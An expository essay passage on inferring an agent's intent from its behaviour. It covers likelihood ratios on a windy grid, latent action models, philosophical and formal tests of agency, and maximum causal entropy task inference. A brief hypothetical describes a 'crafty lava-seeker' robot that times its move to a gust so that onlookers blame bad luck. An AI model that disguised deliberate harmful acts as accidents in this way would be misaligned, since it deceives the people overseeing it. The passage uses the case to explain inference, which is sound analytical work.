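The strength of the wind matters a great deal to an observer who sees only the landing. If both kinds of robot go on choosing as in the table above, the likelihood ratios are as follows:

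| Chance of a gust | Observer sees only the landing | Observer sees "right", then the landing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 to 1 for lava-seeking | Cannot happen |
| 1 in 32 | 24 to 1 for | 97 to 1 against |
| 1 in 10 | 9 to 1 for | 97 to 1 against |
| 1 in 2 | 2 to 1 for | 97 to 1 against |
| Every move | 1 to 1 | 97 to 1 against |

In still air, seeing the landing is as good as seeing the robot's choice. As the wind gets stronger, the landing depends less on that choice, until it is no longer evidence of what the robot chose.

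### Choices that reveal nothing

Only choices can provide evidence of intent, but some don't. If the robot is in a narrow chute and can only go forward, a goal-seeker and a lava-seeker both go forward with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the move doesn't help tell them apart.

The robot may also have several actions that all lead to the same result. A robot that knows a gale will blow it downwards whichever direction it picks has no reason to prefer one, whatever its goal. A robot that does not know about the gale still reveals its goal by choosing to go right, because it thinks its choice will make a difference.

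More often, the agent has a real choice but the same action serves both goals. From the start in column 1, a lava-seeker can reach the nearest red tile by going right and then down, or down and then right. If it has no preference between these routes, it goes right about half the time. A goal-seeker goes right 97% of the time, so seeing "right" favours the goal-seeker by only 2 to 1. If a wall blocked the way down from the start, both robots would go right and the observer would learn nothing. The robot's next choice, in column 2, favours one goal over the other by 97 to 1 because the two goals call for different moves there.

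Repetition does not help in any of these cases, because multiplying by 1 a thousand times still gives 1. To learn more, an observer has to watch the robot somewhere else or change the grid so that the goals require different moves.

How much a choice reveals also depends on the rival hypothesis. Picking "right" in column 2 is strong evidence against lava-seeking, but a robot that chose at random would also pick "right" a quarter of the time. One "right" therefore favors a goal-seeker over a random chooser by only about 4 to 1, while three in a row favor it by about 58 to 1. A robot with no goal that habitually picked "right" would leave the same record as a goal-seeker, so the observer cannot test a goal without also assuming something about how an agent with that goal chooses.

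### When the world responds to what the agent wants

The cancellation assumes that the agent's intent does not affect the world's response once the action is fixed. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) similarly assumes that a person's identity affects what happens next only through the action that person chooses. Such assumptions can fail in several ways.

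The most obvious exception is when something in the world detects the intent and reacts to it, which makes the outcome evidence in its own right. Suppose a safety system reads each robot's stored goal and stops nine out of ten lava-seekers before they reach a red tile, while leaving goal-seekers alone. If a robot chooses to move down and lands on red, the choice favours lava-seeking by 97 to 1, but the fact that the system didn't stop it favours goal-seeking by 10 to 1. Together they leave odds of about 10 to 1 for lava-seeking. People often react to one another's apparent intentions too, for example by stepping aside for someone who looks determined to get past.

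The record may also describe the action too coarsely. A lava-seeker could move right while keeping to the lower edge of its tile, where a gust is more likely to blow it into the lava. If the record contains only the word "right", the landing is some evidence of how the robot carried out the move. If the record also included the robot's position and speed, these details would be part of the action, and the landing would again add no evidence about intent.

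A hidden cause can also affect both the choice and the outcome. Suppose lava-seekers carry a gauge that warns them of gusts. When a gust is coming, a crafty lava-seeker picks right, knowing that the wind will carry it to the lava and that onlookers will blame bad luck. It picks right and lands on red with probability 1/32, because that is how often the warning comes. A goal-seeker with no gauge does the same with probability 0.97 × 1/32. The true likelihood ratio is close to 1, but an observer who doesn't know about the gauge will calculate odds of 97 to 1 against intent. Adding the warning to the description of the state removes the error, because the observer can then see that the robot picked right just when a gust was due.

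A hidden cause that affects only the outcomes is less harmful, but it can still mislead an observer who does not see the choices. Suppose the wind blows all day on one day in 32 and the air is still on other days. One landing favors lava-seeking by 24 to 1, as before. Two landings on the same day favor it by only about 30 to 1, because a goal-seeker that meets the wind once will meet it again that day. The second landing therefore raises the probability of lava-seeking from 0.19 to 0.23, not to 0.85. An observer who saw the robot pick right both times could ignore the wind, because the chance of a windy day is the same for both kinds of robot and cancels.

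### When the record leaves out the actions

An observer who sees only states can still learn about intent, as the camera example showed, by averaging over the actions that the agent might have selected:

P(s′ | s, I) = the sum, over every action a, of P(s′ | s, a) × π_I(a | s)

This calculation requires knowing the dynamics. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about the wind finds that robots leaving column 2 land on red 4% of the time. From the landings alone, the observer can't tell whether gusts are that common and the robots never pick down, or there is no wind and they pick down one time in 25.

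*Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) compares the difficulty to recovering a number from its square. Someone who knows only that the square is 1 cannot tell whether the number was 1 or −1. With video, the ambiguity can arise twice, because different physical movements may look the same on camera, and different actions may produce the same movement when outside influences differ. On the grid, the robot moves one tile down whether it picks down in still air or right in a gust.

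Schur's example is a video of a television that keeps changing channel. The set may be faulty, or someone out of shot may have a remote control. Schur proves that, in general, no number of records of one person's behaviour is enough to separate choice from chance if the records omit the actions. Such records can be enough if they cover several people. If the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and viewers affect the set only through what they choose to do, their choices must explain the difference. The proof requires at least as many people as actions, and their habits must differ enough. The observer can then recover the effects of the actions and how often each person selects them, but needs a few labelled cases to learn which action is which. The observer still cannot distinguish actions with identical effects.

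If the channel changes equally often for everyone, Schur's method attributes the changes to the television. This default is cautious, but it can be wrong. If every robot on the grid sought lava in the same way, they would all land on red at the same high rate, and an observer using this method would wrongly attribute the landings to the wind.

### Robots that learn from video

There is far more video of people and robots at work than recordings of the commands or muscle movements behind it. To use this video, researchers train latent action models, which try to recover the missing actions. One half of the model takes two successive frames and compresses the change between them into a short code, called a latent action. The other half takes the earlier frame and the code and predicts the later frame. Researchers train the halves together to make the prediction accurate, and usually keep the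 code too small to hold a copy of the later frame. They hope the most compact way to encode the change will be to encode what the agent did. A controller can then learn to produce suitable codes, and a small amount of labelled data is enough to learn how to translate them into commands.

The weakness of this method is that it accepts any code that improves the prediction, whatever caused the change. In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model in which each frame is the previous one plus the agent's effect plus the effect of everything else. They proved that the code captures the largest changes, whatever their source. In their simulations, the code captured the agent's effects first when other agents' effects were half as strong. When the other agents' effects were twice as strong, it captured those first, and no code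 size excluded them. Including the true action for 1% of the data solved the problem.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the code contains less information about the action when the demonstrator is more predictable. If an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the program can predict the expert's move from the earlier frame, so the code does not need to include it. A program that learns from recordings of experts may therefore also need some recordings of more varied behaviour.

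In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested programs on four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid, with 5,000 recorded runs of each. They played moving video behind the body, shook the camera and varied the body's colour. A widely copied method called LAPO did worse than training a controller on just the few runs that had labelled actions. Their redesigned version, LAOM, doubled LAPO's performance. Training the code with the true actions for 2.5% of the data improved performance by a factor of 4.2 on average, but the controller still scored 0.44, where 1 is the score of a controller trained with every action labelled.

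*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) compared performance with and without such distractions. The distractions lowered LAPO's score from 0.24 to 0.08 of an expert's on the same four bodies, and its success rate from 0.85 to 0.64 of the expert's on a set of robot-arm tasks. The paper's remedy, MaskLAM, uses an outline of the agent in each frame and counts only the prediction errors inside it, so encoding the background doesn't help. With distractions present, MaskLAM raised the two scores to 0.38 and 0.84 using perfect outlines, and to 0.36 and 0.83 using outlines from off-the-shelf software.

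These scores show that the codes are worse when the background moves, but not how much of a code describes the background. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, measured this by editing pairs of frames. They froze the background by copying it from the first frame into the second, while letting the agent move, and recorded how much the code changed. Then they froze the agent and let the background move. If only the agent's movement affected the code, the background's share of the total response would be 0. These are the averages over the four simulated bodies:

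| Method | How it tries to isolate the agent | Background's share |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO | It does not | 0.76 |
| LAOM | Predicts learned features instead of pixels | 0.40 |
| LAOM with 128,000 labelled actions | Also learns from true actions | 0.25 |
| MaskLAM | Uses an outline of the agent | 0.19 |
| Xie and colleagues' method | Learns a compact summary of the agent's pose | 0.09 |

The background thus accounted for about three quarters of the LAPO code's response. Xie and colleagues' own method trains a short summary of each frame to distinguish that frame from its neighbours. The body's changing pose helps greatly with this, while the scenery and the body's colour help little because they look much the same from one frame to the next.

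The problem also occurs in video of real robots. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, paired recordings of a robot arm with copies in which a different-looking, simulated arm made the same movement. They computed a code from an original first frame and an altered second frame. If the code had contained only the movement, the program would have predicted the original arm in its new position. Its prediction looked more like the replacement arm, so the code had carried over the arm's appearance. When they trained such a program from scratch and used its codes to recover the arm's movement, the error was 0.419, on a scale where 1 is no better than always guessing the average. Training with true actions reduced the error to 0.120.

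Video from a head-mounted camera adds another source of movement. A cup may shift across the picture because the wearer pushed it or because they turned their head. *EgoLAM* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that LAOM's codes could be used to name the human action correctly in 70.56% of cases, but accounted for less than 6% of the variation in wrist movement. A program can therefore recognise that someone lifted a cup without capturing how they moved to lift it.

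Ding and colleagues address this problem by measuring the camera's movement during training and giving it directly to the half of the program that predicts the next frame. The program can then account for the shift caused by a turn of the head without encoding it as an action, much as an observer who knows that a gust has just blown can explain the robot's fall. They also train the code to match measured wrist movements. Robots that learned from these codes and then from expert demonstrations succeeded on 79.38% of a set of simulated tasks, 28.73 percentage points more than robots that learned from expert demonstrations alone.

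Progress on real video is still partial. Xie and colleagues tested their method on six sets of robot recordings, and it reduced the error in recovering the arm's movement on all of them. On one set, the error fell from 0.59 to 0.33, compared with 0.17 for a version trained with true actions. Wrist rotations and gripper commands remained hard to recover, perhaps because they change the picture little. An observer judging intent may need these details, since whether the gripper closed can distinguish picking something up from brushing against it.

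Outlining the agent would not solve the problem on the windy grid, because a gust moves the robot itself. A video of the robot dropping onto lava looks the same whether the robot chose to move down or the wind pushed it. A latent action model would give both moves the same code, and a controller that learned to reproduce that code would drive into the lava. The observer would need the robot's commands, the strength of the wind, or recordings of several robots with different habits to tell the two cases apart. The outlining software also needs a person to decide which moving object is the agent and mark it in the first frame.

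## When a moving thing counts as an agent

Before inferring a goal from the path of a moving thing, an observer has to decide whether the thing was making choices. A boulder that rolls down a hill into lava has no goal, but a program that infers goals would probably output "reach the lava" if it were given the boulder's path as a demonstration. The argument that only choices are evidence of intent does not prevent this error, because it starts from a record already divided into choices and the world's responses.

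### The dispute over purpose

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing a gap between how things are and some other state. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) turned this idea into a definition of purpose that an observer could apply without looking inside the object.

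"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) first classifies behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because its hands move in an orderly way without moving towards any final condition.

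The torpedo works by negative feedback, which means its distance from the goal controls what it does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal, though not always during the movement. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim, so it has to use what it saw beforehand.

On this definition the boulder has no purpose, because its motion is passive. A thermostat that switches a heater on and off to hold a room at 20 degrees does have a purpose, as does a robot that steers back towards the charger after a gust. Feedback can also reveal the goal of a failed attempt. If the robot corrects its course towards yellow three times before the wind drops it on red, the corrections suggest that its goal was yellow.

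Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague. The philosopher Richard Taylor thought there were more serious problems. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out, for example, that their definition of behaviour covers a perfectly still object with other things moving around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper, and complained that he had offered no account of his own.

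Taylor supplied one in a rejoinder later that year. Vazquez-Chanlatte quotes it as the definition of purposefulness and cites the rejoinder as its source. It has three parts:

- a desire, felt or not, for some future object, event or state of affairs;
- a belief, tacit or explicit, that certain behaviour will help to bring it about;
- the behaviour itself.

Taylor used "belief" broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

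One advantage of this definition is that it applies even when the goal does not exist. Suppose the robot sets off for its charger, unaware that someone has removed it. The missing charger cannot send a signal, but the robot is still trying to charge. The drawback is that an observer can see only the third part, the behaviour, and has to infer the other two.

Taylor took the idea from the philosopher C. J. Ducasse, whose 1926 paper *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* also required that the desire and the belief jointly cause the act. Davidson's theory of intentional action later included the same requirement. A prospector who digs for gold meets Ducasse's conditions, but a squirrel that stores nuts meets them only if it believes that the nuts will keep it from starving in winter and wants them to.

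Ducasse also considered a water tank with a ball float. Drawing off water lowers the ball, which opens the intake and refills the tank. Ducasse called this self-correcting process purely mechanical, and thought that people describe the original water level as an "end" only because they want it restored. The same reasoning counts against attributing a purpose to the thermostat. He argued that an explanation in terms of purpose has to be weighed against mechanical explanations on the usual grounds, such as how simple each is and how probable it was beforehand. Computer scientists later expressed this comparison as a calculation.

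### Comparing an agent with a device

They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The intentional stance is a poor choice for a falling stone because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly.

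Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of this kind using Bayes' rule. A device follows a fixed rule that links what it has just met to what it does next. An agent has a goal and usually picks an action that serves it. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the possible device rules, and find how probable the observed moves are under each. Average the results, giving each rule a weight.
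2. List the possible goals and work out the best moves for each. Find how probable the observed moves are for an agent with that goal, averaging over how reliably it picks the best move.
3. Average over the goals.
4. Start with even odds between "agent" and "device", and multiply by the ratio of the two averages.

They tried this on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the only possible goals. A device could respond to its own last move and to whatever was in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or more than 100 trillion rules that always give the same move in the same situation. The devices in the test could also deviate from such rules at random. The results work out at roughly these odds:

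| What the object did | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route produced stronger evidence of agency than the direct one. The route was longer and the balloon was hard to reach, so a goal still explained the moves much better than a simple reaction could. In another run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The test favoured "device" when Orseau and colleagues assumed that agents never change their goals, but it clearly favoured "agent" when they allowed for occasional changes.

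The random run shows a drawback of allowing only two answers. "Device" won only because it explained the 100 moves less poorly than the other answer did. An observer who assumed that every direction was equally likely at every step would have predicted those moves better than either average did.

A related weakness is that the boulder can be classed as an agent. Suppose it rolls straight down ten tiles into lava, an observer records this as ten choices of "down", and the possible goals are the lava and a charger uphill. If an agent wanted the lava, the probability that it would choose "down" ten times, averaged over every level of reliability from 0 to 1, is 1/11. An agent that wanted the charger would almost never do this, so the average over both goals is about 1/22. For a device with a fixed tendency to move in each of the four directions, the probability averaged over all possible tendencies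 is 1/286. The odds are therefore 13 to 1 that the boulder is an agent.

The calculation goes wrong because none of its devices accounts for gravity. If the observer replaces them with the rule "roll downhill", which predicts all ten moves with certainty, the odds become 22 to 1 in favor of a device. The test can reject an agent only if the observer has thought of the right mechanism. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge, so they call their definition of agency relative.

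They follow Dennett in placing the thermostat close to the line between device and agent, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A program that plays go well, such as the neural network inside DeepMind's AlphaGo, is far from the line. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a great deal, even if the network only reacts to each position without looking ahead.

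### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, suggest asking whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. A company that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if someone widened the pipe, so it is not an agent. They raise the rock as a case against Orseau's test, which considers only what a system actually does. The rock stops the water so well that an observer who looks only at results might conclude that this was its goal.

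The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and on the left otherwise. The mouse can set off left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way. It gets the cheese 70% of the time if it heads right and 30% of the time if it heads left.

An experimenter changes the rules and gives the mouse enough trials to learn the new ones. Suppose the ice now sends the mouse the wrong way three times in four. A mouse that wants cheese will start heading left, because that is now the better way to end up on the right. If the experimenter instead leaves the ice alone and moves the cheese to the left nine times in ten, the mouse will also start heading left.

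Two further checks establish why it switched:

- The experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant, so that its movement no longer affects where it ends up. If it had been adapting for the sake of the results, it will stop responding to changes in the ice or the cheese.
- The experimenter lets the mouse move normally but makes its chance of getting cheese independent of its position. It will then stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

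The first check accounts for the fact that boulders also change course when someone reshapes the hill. A boulder follows the new slope whether or not its path has any further effects, so it is not responding to consequences.

On the windy grid, an experimenter could rewire the robot so that "right" moves it left. A robot that discovers this and is trying to reach the charger will begin to pick "left". Similarly, a robot that wants to avoid lava should move to the top row if the experimenter makes the wind stronger. But a robot that doesn't know about the change will carry on as before and look no more adaptable than the rock. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals, but the proof assumes that agents learn of each change and always respond in the best way.

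The method also requires experiments, so an observer with a single recording cannot use it. Recordings from days with different winds might partly substitute for experiments if the robot knew about the wind each time.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They also identify a fault in *Discovering Agents*, an earlier paper MacDermott worked on. The experimenter has to decide which parts of the situation count as rules that can change, such as how slippery the ice is. Whether the mouse counts as an agent then depends on whether the experimenter's model represents these rules separately.

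The new score measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than guessing at random does:

1. Choose a possible goal.
2. For each level of success at that goal, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. In a Markov decision process, a single number generates all of these policies. It is the rationality parameter, which says how reliably the agent picks actions that serve the goal.
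3. Choose the rationality parameter that best predicts what the agent did.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the agent's choices, and subtract the same figure for random guessing.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best policy predicts its choices with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

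MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on a grid of four rows and ten columns, with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The agent had to reach the top right corner. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four. The best policy's score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then to 16.8, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. With four squares, the score rose slightly to 18.9. When the program could search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent always made for the nearest goal square and the program could therefore find a narrower goal.

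In a study of hazards, an agent that always avoids lava can score as highly as one that always seeks it, because the lava's position predicts both agents' behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple remedy, which is to make the score negative for any agent that does worse at the goal than random behaviour would.

The boulder's score depends on which options the observer lists. It scores 0 if the observer gives it only one option at each step, but it can get full marks for seeking lava if the observer lists four directions and records that it "picked" down every time. Releasing it from other places would help, since on the far side of the hill it would roll away from the lava. A ball in a bowl is harder to rule out as an agent, because it rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts. To know that neither object had a choice, the observer has to know something about how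 they work, such as that they have no motors.

### Where the thermostat divides the tests

| Test | Boulder | Thermostat | Robot that plans its route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback towards a goal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Desire, belief and behaviour | No | No | Yes, if a stored goal and map count as desire and belief |
| Agent or device | Device, if the observer knows about gravity | Borderline | Agent, given a long enough record |
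| Adapts when its actions have different effects | No | Not by itself | Yes, if it learns of the change |
| Goal predicts better than chance | No, if it has only one option | Yes | Yes |

Kenton and colleagues argue that whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the observer includes the process that created it. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an installed thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, but designers who knew about the swap would have built the thermostat differently. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with its design process. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The program's policy is fixed after training, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

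An observer can create or remove an agent by moving the boundary, but the choice of boundary is not arbitrary once the observer has specified whose intent is in question. It has consequences that the observer can check. If a person aims a boulder at the lava and pushes, the boulder and the person together pass the test, and the path is good evidence of what the person wanted but no evidence of what the boulder wanted. Likewise, if a robot with a fixed policy drives onto lava because someone moved the charger after training, the route may be evidence of the conditions its designers expected.

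A more basic objection to Dennett's view is that agency seems to depend on us if we are justified in treating something as an agent whenever doing so helps us predict it. A beginner would need to assume the robot had a goal to predict its moves, but an observer who understood every circuit in it would not. Even infants treat people and machines differently, so perhaps the distinction reflects observers' habits more than the things they observe.

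The objection is right about the agent-or-device test, whose result for the boulder changed when the observer learned about gravity. It is weaker against the test of changing what actions do. Whether the robot would pick "left" after someone reversed its controls is a fact about the robot, and it is the same for an expert and a beginner. The expert will also predict the switch, though perhaps without needing to think about goals. Observers can agree about which things adapt in this way even if they disagree about how useful the word "agent" is.

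### Does intent require a mind?

Vazquez-Chanlatte adopts Taylor's definition, which mentions desires and beliefs, but does not require a machine to really have them before anyone can infer its intent. In the thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte claims no deep insight into the nature of complex agents such as humans and aims only to predict what a competent agent will do. It therefore does not matter whether the agent is a person, or whether it plans with a slightly different model of the world. On this approach, "the robot wants to charge" means that a model with that goal predicts the robot well.

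The case for requiring more is that a model can predict well for the wrong reason. Suppose a robot plays back the moves another robot once made on its way to the charger. On the same grid in still air, a model that attributes the goal of charging to the second robot will predict every step. But this robot has no information about the charger, and will follow the same path even if someone moves the charger. Any intent the path shows is that of the robot that first made the moves.

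A supporter of prediction can answer that the model was tested too narrowly and would have failed once the charger moved. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score has this weakness, since it only measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the circumstances observed. They suggest either measuring behaviour after deliberate changes, as Kenton and colleagues do, or looking inside the system to see what it is tracking, although methods for doing this with neural networks were still immature when they wrote.

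After such tests, the two positions differ less than their wording suggests. Taylor did not require the desire to be felt, and Ducasse thought it made no essential difference whether we describe belief and desire in terms of consciousness or of nerve currents. Ducasse did require that they cause the behaviour. A robot whose stored goal and map together determine its route could meet that condition, and we would not need to settle whether it is conscious.

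In technical use, people often call something an agent on weaker grounds. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes a practical vocabulary for AI systems that are called agents, whether or not they meet deeper criteria of agency. It cites two notions of agency that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished in 1995. The weak notion covers systems that act autonomously, interact with other agents, respond to their surroundings and take the initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

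An observer who wants to know whether the robot will enter the lava again needs only a predictive model that still works when the wind changes or the charger moves. The model must include the robot's beliefs, because a robot that thinks red means paint and a robot that wants to enter lava may follow the same path today but different paths once someone explains the colours. A court deciding whether a person caused harm purposely has to establish what that person actually had in mind, even if a model that assumes they acted purposely predicts their behaviour correctly.

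## Computing whether the hazard was part of the task

An observer can calculate what the robot on the windy grid was trying to do by listing some possible tasks, working out how a robot attempting each one would probably behave, and seeing which task makes the actual choices most likely. "Reach yellow and avoid red" can fit best even though the robot ended in lava, because a robot with that task would probably have picked right both times.

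Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia define the problem as a search for the task specification φ that maximises

P(records | φ, dynamics) × P(φ)

The first factor is the likelihood of the records if the agent was attempting φ, and the second is the prior probability of φ, so the search finds the rule with the highest posterior probability. If that rule accepts only behaviour that touches lava, the lava was part of the task, but if it rejects such behaviour, the robot failed at its task.

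The likelihood is the hard part, because a rule that sorts behaviour into success and failure does not predict how an agent will behave. If the observer assumes that the agent always makes the best move, a single clumsy step has probability zero under the true task and permanently rules that task out. The observer therefore needs a model in which the agent usually but not always makes good choices.

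### Maximum entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. A fair coin has more entropy than a loaded one. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to choose the most uncertain distribution that fits what is known, to avoid extra assumptions. Here the observer knows, or assumes, how often the agent succeeds at its task.

In their 2018 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues applied this principle to whole paths. The result is

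P(path | φ) = w(path) × e^(λ·φ(path)) / Z

Here w(path) is the product of the probabilities of the world's responses, φ(path) is 1 if the path does the task and 0 if it doesn't, and Z makes the path probabilities add up to 1. The number λ is the weight on success, and a larger λ makes successful paths more probable.

The formula simplifies because a path either succeeds or fails. Let p be how often the agent succeeds, and q how often an agent choosing at random would succeed. Each successful path is then p/q times as likely as it would be under random behaviour, and each failed path is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely.

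Suppose demonstrators succeed 90% of the time at whatever they attempt. A robot moving at random might avoid lava 80% of the time, but reach yellow without touching lava only 5% of the time. Compared with random behaviour, a demonstration that reaches yellow and avoids lava is about 1.1 times as likely (0.9/0.8) if the goal was only to avoid lava, and 18 times as likely (0.9/0.05) if the goal was to do both. Success at something that rarely happens by chance is strong evidence that the agent was trying to do it.

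On its own, the likelihood favours overly narrow tasks, because the task hardest to do by chance is "follow exactly this path". Vazquez-Chanlatte warns of this overfitting and counters it with a prior that favours rules with short descriptions.

The 2018 paper tested the method on a robot that already had rules to recharge and avoid lava, but not the rule to dry off before recharging if it got wet. The program had five demonstrations and 930 candidate rules. When one rule is a stricter version of another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter one always scores at least as well, so the program could skip many candidates. It calculated the success rate of random behaviour only 172 times and found the exact missing rule in about 95 seconds.

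### A gamble and a safe move

The 2018 formula goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the wind has picked up and a robot must choose between two routes to the charger. The short route past the lava succeeds half the time, and the safe route succeeds 90% of the time. Let the weight on success be 5.

Since e⁵ is about 148.4, each successful path counts 148.4 times as much as a failed one of the same prior probability. The totals for the two routes are:

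- Gamble: 0.5 × 148.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 74.7
- Safe route: 0.9 × 148.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 133.7

The robot therefore gambles with probability 74.7/(74.7 + 133.7), or about 0.36. Failure contributes only 0.5 of the gamble's 74.7, so under this model the gamble fails 0.7% of the time. In reality it fails half the time. The formula has shifted probability towards successful paths whether they succeeded because of the robot's choice or because of the wind, as if the robot controlled both. The model gives the robot an overall success rate of 99.7%, although no robot on this grid can do better than 90%.

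The remedy is the principle of maximum causal entropy, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia adapted to task specifications. Causal entropy measures the uncertainty of each choice given only what has happened so far. Vazquez-Chanlatte compares causal and non-causal entropy to two ways of describing a race. A live commentator knows only the runners' positions up to that moment, while someone writing afterwards can use the finish to fill in what came before. The 2018 model uses hindsight to predict choices that the robot had to make without it.

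The causal policy comes from working backwards from the end of the task. Let h be everything that has happened so far.

1. When time runs out, the value V(h) is λ if the agent has done the task and 0 if it hasn't.
2. The value of an action, Q(h, a), is the average of V over the states to which the action may lead, weighted by their probabilities.
3. At each earlier choice, V(h) = ln Σ e^(Q(h, a)), where the sum runs over the available actions.
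4. The agent picks action a with probability e^(Q(h, a) − V(h)).

The expression in step 3 is a soft maximum. For values of 2.5 and 4.5 it gives 4.63, slightly more than the larger of the two. Replacing it with an ordinary maximum gives the standard calculation for an agent that always chooses the best action. The weight λ is the rationality parameter, and when it is 0 the agent chooses at random. The observer can adjust λ until the policy succeeds as often as the demonstrator does.

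The gamble is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the safe route is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The robot gambles with probability e^2.5/(e^2.5 + e^4.5), or about 0.12. If it gambles, it fails half the time, because the calculation doesn't change the odds of the wind. Doubling the weight to 10 reduces the probability of gambling to 0.02 in the causal model but leaves it at 0.36 in the non-causal one.

Now suppose that an observer wants to know whether a robot was trying to reach the charger or choosing at random between the routes. These are the likelihood ratios, with the weight still at 5:

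| What the robot did | Causal model | Non-causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Took the safe route and arrived | 1.8 to 1 for trying | 1.4 to 1 for trying |
| Took the safe route and slipped | 1.8 to 1 for trying | 104 to 1 against |
| Gambled and arrived | 4.2 to 1 against | 1.4 to 1 for trying |
| Gambled and slipped | 4.2 to 1 against | 104 to 1 against |

Only the choice of route matters in the causal model, as it should once the world's responses cancel, whereas only the outcome matters in the non-causal model. Under the non-causal model, a robot that sensibly took the safe route and slipped by accident appears almost certainly not to have been trying, so the slip counts heavily against the true task. A smaller weight reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If the observer sets the non-causal model's success rate to a realistic 85%, a slip on the safe route still counts 2 to 1 against the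 true task.

The two models agree when every action has only one possible result or when the agent fixes all its moves in advance. In other cases, the causal model also has the smallest worst-case prediction error among policies with the same success rate. This gives an observer who is unsure how the agent chooses some protection against a badly wrong model.

### Six demonstrations and one failure

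Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the causal model on an eight-by-eight grid, where one move in 32 slipped to the left. The task was to recharge within ten steps while avoiding lava and following the rule about drying off when wet. The program received six unlabeled demonstrations. Five succeeded. In the sixth, the agent got wet and kept slipping left, so it ran out of time before it could dry off.

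They compared eight candidate tasks. Each score below is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, comparing an agent with that task to one that moves at random:

| Candidate task | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
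| All three rules | 27 |

The demonstrations were about 160,000 times more likely under the true task than under the next best candidate, a difference of 12 in natural log-likelihood. The program found the true task even though one of the six demonstrations was an unlabelled failure.

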